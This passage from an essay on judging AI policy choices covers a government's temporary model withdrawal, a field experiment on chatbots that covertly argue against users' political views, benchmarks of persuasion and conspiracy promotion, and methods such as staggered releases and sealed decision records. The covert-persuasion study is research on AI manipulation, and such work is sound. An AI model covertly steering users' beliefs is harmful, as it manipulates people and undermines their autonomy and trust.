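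The withdrawal shows that a government had the power to remove a leading model and could reverse the decision within three weeks, which answers two of the five questions. The absence of a disaster in those 19 days would be almost no evidence that the order prevented any harm. Suppose the two models would have enabled an average of two serious attacks a year if they had stayed available. There would still have been a 90% chance of no attack in 19 days. Customers could also have used other companies' models in the meantime.

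Researchers might learn more from common, minor misuse, such as attempts to write fraudulent emails. They could check whether such misuse fell while the models were unavailable and whether it rose on rival services. To judge the decision itself, they would also need to know what evidence the government had on 12 June and what had changed by 1 July.

### A direct test of covert persuasion

Many people worry that a company could quietly instruct its chatbot to influence voters. Experiments in which people agree to a conversation make this look alarming. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations and found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

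Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether weeks of subtle persuasion would have an even larger effect. They built their own chatbot service, recruited American voters and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of the voters to different versions for eight weeks.

One version argued against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others behaved normally. At the end, some people who had used a normal version had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

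| Treatment | Change in attitude, in standard deviations | Change in support for a monthly payment of $1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The 1-point estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero or nearly 4 points. Even so, it is far below 21.

Velez and colleagues expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the arguments. After five weeks only a third had, because people rarely brought up anything relevant. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to every version, and the share rose to 60%.

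The rarity of the covert arguments explains only part of their small effect. Being in the covert group raised the chance of having at least one conversation with the intended argument by 51 percentage points. If each of those people had changed as much as people did after the open conversation, the average effect would have been 0.18 standard deviations (0.51 × 0.36), more than five times the real figure. The covert arguments were evidently also weaker. They typically came to 54 words in a conversation about something else, compared with 212 words in the open one.

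Timing may explain some of the remaining gap, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately. People who had an opportunity for a covert argument in the last 24 hours showed a larger effect than the rest, but still a much smaller one than the open conversation produced. This comparison was not randomized, because it depended on what people chose to discuss.

The experiment doesn't show that covert persuasion is harmless. A 1-point shift could decide a close election, and a company could train a model to be more persuasive instead of just changing its instructions. Participants also knew they were in a study. On the other hand, the researchers chose a topic on which few people have firm views, and opinions on abortion or immigration would probably have been harder to change. Users of the covert version were also more likely to think the chatbot was trying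 to persuade them and less willing to recommend it or keep using it, which gives companies a commercial reason not to try covert persuasion.

Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, arguing that persuasion in studies does not carry over to the real world. The field experiment supports this claim for subtle hints from a general-purpose assistant. It is less relevant to a campaign that gets voters to join an open argument, and Velez and colleagues themselves expect opportunities for persuasion to grow as people use chatbots more.

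The result still changes the priorities for a regulator with limited staff, because open persuasion has the larger effect and developers can influence it. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that models could strengthen belief in conspiracy theories as well as weaken it. Instructing a model to give only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote these theories.

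That instruction is an easy alternative available now, but whoever sets up the chatbot can leave it out. The protection would be more reliable if developers trained it into the model, and GPT-5.2, one of the models the researchers tested, almost always refused to promote conspiracies. But training offers limited protection once people can download a model and retrain it.

### Making today's choices easier to judge

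Companies can run tests like this one on many AI products, because they can show different versions to different people. Duckworth and Milkman (2022) note in *A guide to megastudies* that laws are much harder to assign at random than messages or small payments, and that reliable results often require tens or hundreds of thousands of people. The largest chatbots have far more users than that.

Only AI companies with millions of users have large enough samples to test whether a safeguard reduces rare harms. If one user in 100,000 suffers a serious injury each month and a safeguard halves the risk, a one-month trial needs about 4.7 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Academics can't run that trial by themselves, so a regulator that wants the results would have to require companies to run it or to give outsiders access.

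#### Staggered releases

A company about to release a feature to everyone could release it to a few regions at a time, in random order. For a few months, people in the later regions would serve as a comparison group. Facebook's spread from college to college accidentally produced useful evidence in this way, although the order was not random. Companies should randomise whole schools or towns when people affect one another, since a teenager whose friends all use a companion chatbot may be affected even without using it.

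The same method works for safeguards, although it delays the protection for some people. The delay is easiest to justify when nobody knows whether the safeguard helps, or when a company can't introduce it everywhere at once anyway.

#### Dated forecasts

The Social Science Prediction Platform, which BITSS describes in *Forecasting Social Science Results*, lets researchers record forecasts before an experiment's results are known. AI companies and regulators could do the same before a model is released. For example, they could record how likely they think a serious incident is within a year if the model is released now, and how likely if it is released after three more months of testing.

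Normally people can score only one of those forecasts, because only one of the two things happens, but a staggered release lets them score both. Over several years, they could learn whose forecasts about AI safeguards deserve attention and how much to discount them. The dated forecasts would also protect people who later judge these choices from hindsight bias.

#### Records of decisions

Later researchers will want to know which alternatives a company considered, what they would have cost, who made the choice, and which test results they had seen. If companies have to publish all of this immediately, staff may stop writing it down. An independent archive that keeps the records sealed for several years would reduce that risk, though courts could still demand them.

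Incident reports also need to include information about use. From 2027, California will require companion chatbot companies to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. If the number doubles, the cause could be more distress, better detection, or twice as many users. Researchers can distinguish these explanations only if they know how many people used the product and how the company's detection changed.

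A company can keep an old AI model and run it again exactly as it was, which gives researchers a kind of evidence that historians of petrol and medicines never had. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. In 2040, researchers could give such a model a test that nobody had thought of in 2025, and give the same test to a rejected version if the company had kept one. They would still need records from the time to work out what harm the model did, because they could not recreate the people who used it.

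The archive should also include decisions that seem to have turned out well, so that researchers can study more than disasters.
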